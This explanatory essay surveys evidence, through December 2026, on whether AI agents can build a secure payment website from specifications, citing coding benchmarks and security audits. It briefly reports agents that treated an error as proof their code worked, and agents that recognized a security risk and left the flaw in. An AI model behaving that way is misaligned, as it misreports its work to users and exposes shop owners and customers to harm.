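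## Whether AI can build the payment website, from 2023 to December 2026

Much of the difficulty of the payment website task is in the server code, and neither the customers nor the site's owner can easily tell whether that code is correct.

### One purchase, from product page to refund

Suppose a shop sells T-shirts for $20 and takes cards through Stripe. When a customer clicks "buy", the browser should send the shop's server only the product and quantity, and the server should look up the price in its own database. If the browser also sends the price and the server accepts it, anyone who edits the request can buy a shirt for a dollar. Honest customers still pay $20, so normal purchases don't reveal the flaw. Stripe also takes amounts in cents, so a server that sends "20" is requesting 20 cents, and the payment fails because that is below Stripe's minimum charge.

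Next, the server requests a checkout page for $20 from Stripe, identifying itself with a secret key, a long string that works like a password. The customer types the card number into Stripe's page, so it never reaches the shop. If the agent that built the site put the key in the code that browsers download, checkout still works, but any visitor can copy the key and act as the shop.

After the payment, Stripe sends the customer back to the shop's "thank you" page. Anyone can open that page by typing its address, so the server needs to confirm the payment with Stripe. It can look up the payment's status when the customer returns, or it can wait for a webhook, a message that Stripe sends directly to the server. The server has to verify Stripe's signature on each webhook, because otherwise a stranger could send a fake message that marks an order as paid. A shop that only checks when the customer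 returns misses the order of someone who pays and then closes the browser tab.

The server can now record the order as paid. Stripe sometimes sends the same webhook twice, and if the server doesn't detect the duplicate, the shop may ship two shirts. If the customer wants a refund, the server must check that the person approving it works for the shop and that the total refunded doesn't exceed $20.

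An owner who tests the shop by buying one shirt would notice a payment that fails, but would probably miss every other fault.

### Security tests and a public failure in 2025

Researchers tested parts of this task before anyone tested the whole. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 392 backend tasks, covering 28 small applications in each of 14 programming frameworks. The model gets a description of the application and writes the code without help. The testers check that the code works, then attack it with real exploits. The tasks don't include building a frontend.

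In the same year, a public vulnerability record described a flaw in sites made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from conversations with the user. The sites' databases had inadequate rules about who could read which entries, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports that the record rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. A T-shirt shop with this flaw could expose its customers' names and addresses even if their card numbers were safe with Stripe.

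### Whole websites, built without help

The closest test to the survey task is *Vibe Code Bench*, which Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, released in November 2025. The company called it "zero to one" internally because the agents have to build applications from scratch (Krishnan 2025, *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*).

In the accompanying paper, also called *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), Tran, Nashold and colleagues describe 100 web application specifications, written from a non-technical point of view. They keep 50 for the main test. A coding agent gets up to five hours per application, with a terminal, a browser and a version of Stripe that accepts fake cards, but it cannot ask questions. Another model then uses the finished site in a browser and works through scripted workflows, such as creating an account and posting a message. A workflow passes if at least 90% of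 its steps succeed, and the score is the average share of workflows passed. The testing model agreed with human testers on 86% of steps, while the humans agreed with one another on 89% to 94%.

Nine of the 50 applications need Stripe. Tran and colleagues report separate scores for the two that need only Stripe and the seven that also send email. Combining the two groups gives:

| | No outside services (37 sites) | Stripe, with or without email (9 sites) |
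|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 71% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 38% |
| Average of 16 models | 34% | 13% |

Payments probably don't explain the whole drop, since sites that needed only email also scored lower than those that needed neither. A few of the nine payment sites probably worked almost completely and most hardly worked at all, which would average out to 38%. The top models' scores tended to be very low or very high, and GPT-5.3-Codex most often scored either below 12.5% or above 87.5%. Among the five best models, only 8.8% of applications passed every workflow.

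The agents' standing instructions also helped with security. They required agents to use Stripe's own checkout page, keep secret keys out of the code, and have the server check with Stripe whether each payment had succeeded. That rules out several of the worst faults in the T-shirt shop. But the instructions also told agents to rely on this check instead of webhooks, which leaves the problem of the closed tab. Tran and colleagues did not look for security flaws, and clicking through a site would not reveal whether a customer could change the price by editing a request.

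### Adding payments to existing software

Payment companies have run tests in which agents start with existing software. In *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, Liang and Ho of Stripe describe 11 coding environments that include test keys. Automated checks run the finished software, and some also look for the matching payment in Stripe's records. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that involved both frontend and backend.

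The same model scored only 21% on Vibe Code Bench. The two tests use different tools and scoring, so the gap is hard to interpret precisely. Still, it suggests that models from late 2025 could often write payment code but had more trouble building a whole site around it.

Stripe earns money when businesses connect to it, so it benefits if agents look good at this. Liang and Ho are nevertheless frank about the failures, and write that "payments require 100% accuracy". Some agents tested their work with a made-up customer and took the resulting error as proof that the code worked. In another case, an agent accidentally clicked out of the payment form and gave up, although reloading the page would have fixed the problem.

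*Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers more of what happens after checkout. The researchers work for Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay. The benchmark has 18 tasks, which use existing business applications. In half of them the agent has to get a payment working, and in the other half the payment already works and the agent has to protect it against repeated confirmations, forged messages, unsafe refunds and similar problems.

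Claude Opus 4.8 met 84% of the requirements on the first kind of task and 85% on the second. With Alipay's written guidance for agents, which the company has an interest in promoting, the scores rose to 93% and 90%. Results varied a lot by product. For payments on a desktop website, the closest match to the T-shirt shop, the model met 87% of the basic requirements without the guidance and all of them with it. On an app where customers booked online but paid offline, it met only 50% without the guidance.

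These figures are shares of requirements met, not of sites finished, so an integration that meets 90% of the requirements could still fail to check signatures.

### Security in 2026

Deng and colleagues audited 200 publicly available web applications that people had built almost entirely with Lovable or Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They confirmed 1,186 exploitable flaws, and 182 of the applications (91%) had at least one. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. One application's login code did not check passwords and contained a note to add the check later. The most common cause, accounting for 55% of flaws, was the agent omitting a security rule that the user had not stated, such as checking permissions on the server.

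The audit has no comparison group of sites written by people. It also doesn't measure what an agent does alone, because users helped build the projects. Deng and colleagues came closer to measuring that in a follow-up experiment. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and gave the same job to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. The flaw came back in 26% of runs. The rate fell to 11% when the request said the code should be ready for production, and rose to 46% when the request contained detailed technical instructions, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgment.

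This matters for the survey task, which supplies a "set of specifications". Long specifications that omit security could produce a worse site than a short request. But the survey question asks for secure payment integration, which should work somewhat like the request for production-ready code. Still, across all versions of the experiment, in about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, the agent had recognized the risk and left the flaw in.

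Other sources also report security flaws in AI-written code. *VibeGuard* (2026) reports that a Georgia Tech project had traced 74 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best agent in April 2026 scored 85% for working code but 24% for secure code. Endor Labs sells security products, and its tasks cover 77 known types of vulnerability, so the 24% score is weak evidence of how often an ordinary site is insecure.

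*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports the newest BaxBench results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 built the 28 applications in each of two frameworks. In one framework, 23 applications worked, and 16 of those also withstood the attacks. In the other, 24 worked and 18 of those withstood the attacks. The highest possible score for working and withstanding the attacks is 26, because the security tests for two applications can never return a pass. Flaws in the tests also caused some of the other failures. For instance, code that requires longer passwords fails when the test tries to register a user with the password "pass1". But each application faces only one to four security tests, so passing them doesn't show that it is secure in general.

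Claude Opus 4.7 was also well behind the best model in November 2026, which scored 94% on Vibe Code Bench to its 71%. A newer model might do better on security too, but there is some reason for doubt, because Deng and colleagues found that OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6-Sol reintroduced the flaws they tested for about as often as Terra did.

### The evidence from November 2026

On 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Vibe Code Bench with 93.8%. It took about 41 minutes and $22 per application. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 20%. According to Vals AI, no model yet consistently builds applications that pass every test.

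Vals AI gives no separate payment score for the newer models, but the overall score sets a minimum. Fable 5.2's failures add up to 6.2% of 50 applications, or about 3.1 applications. Even if all of them fell on the nine that need Stripe, its average on those nine would be

1 − 3.1/9 ≈ 65%

The true figure is probably much higher, because some failures must have occurred elsewhere. The best model in the paper by Tran and colleagues scored 38%.

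General measures of AI ability also improved. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models can do some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. An experienced developer might need two or three working days to build the T-shirt shop, so its size is no longer an obvious obstacle. This evidence is only indirect, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, whereas some faults in a payment site surface only when someone attacks it. A 50% success rate is also too low for a shop owner to rely on.

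### Has AI done the task?

The answer depends partly on two ambiguities in the question. One is whether a site that uses ready-made services is built "from scratch". A site that uses Stripe almost certainly qualifies, because the question asks only for payment integration. The agents in Vibe Code Bench also used Supabase, a service that provides databases and user accounts. A strict reader might object that Supabase supplies much of the backend, though many human developers use it too.

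The other question is whether setting up accounts and keys counts as human input. Someone has to open an account with the payment provider and prove who owns the business before the shop can take real money. In the tests, people supplied working test keys in advance. The survey question excludes only further human input after the specifications and doesn't require real sales, so it seems fair to treat the keys as part of the specifications. The standing instructions in Vibe Code Bench are similar, because the same text was used for all 100 applications and a lab could build it into its system.

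With those readings, the conditions look like this in December 2026:

| Condition | Best evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Works from specifications, with no further human input | Vibe Code Bench allows no contact during the build | Yes |
| Working frontend and backend | Fable 5.2 passes 94% of workflows | Usually |
| Working payments | Fable 5.2 passes at least 65% of workflows on sites with Stripe | Probably, most of the time |
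| Secure payments | Opus 4.7 builds 16 to 18 of 28 backends that work and resist attack | Not shown reliably |

An agent had probably built a working payment site without help at least once by March 2026, when Tran and colleagues published their results. They did not show that any of these sites were secure, but some of the simpler ones may well have been, with Stripe's own checkout page and a server-side check of each payment. By November 2026 the best agents were close to reliable at building working sites, but it is unclear whether they can reliably build secure ones, because no published test involves attacking complete payment sites built by the newest models.

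The survey's standard is lower than that, since a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year. A lab working on this one task could add security instructions and have other agents attack each site before delivering it. When Deng and colleagues gave their agent security instructions, the share of runs in which flaws came back fell from 26% to 12%. Given what ordinary models could do by March 2026 without such effort, the task was probably feasible at some point in 2025.

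Nobody seems to have formally judged whether AI has reached this milestone. Grace and colleagues named no judge when they published the question, and Levermore graded the survey's tasks before AI Impacts added this one. On the evidence so far, the task became feasible two or three years before 2028, the year by which the 2023 respondents gave it at least a 50% chance. Someone who requires proof that the sites are consistently secure would consider the question still open, with about two years left in the forecast.
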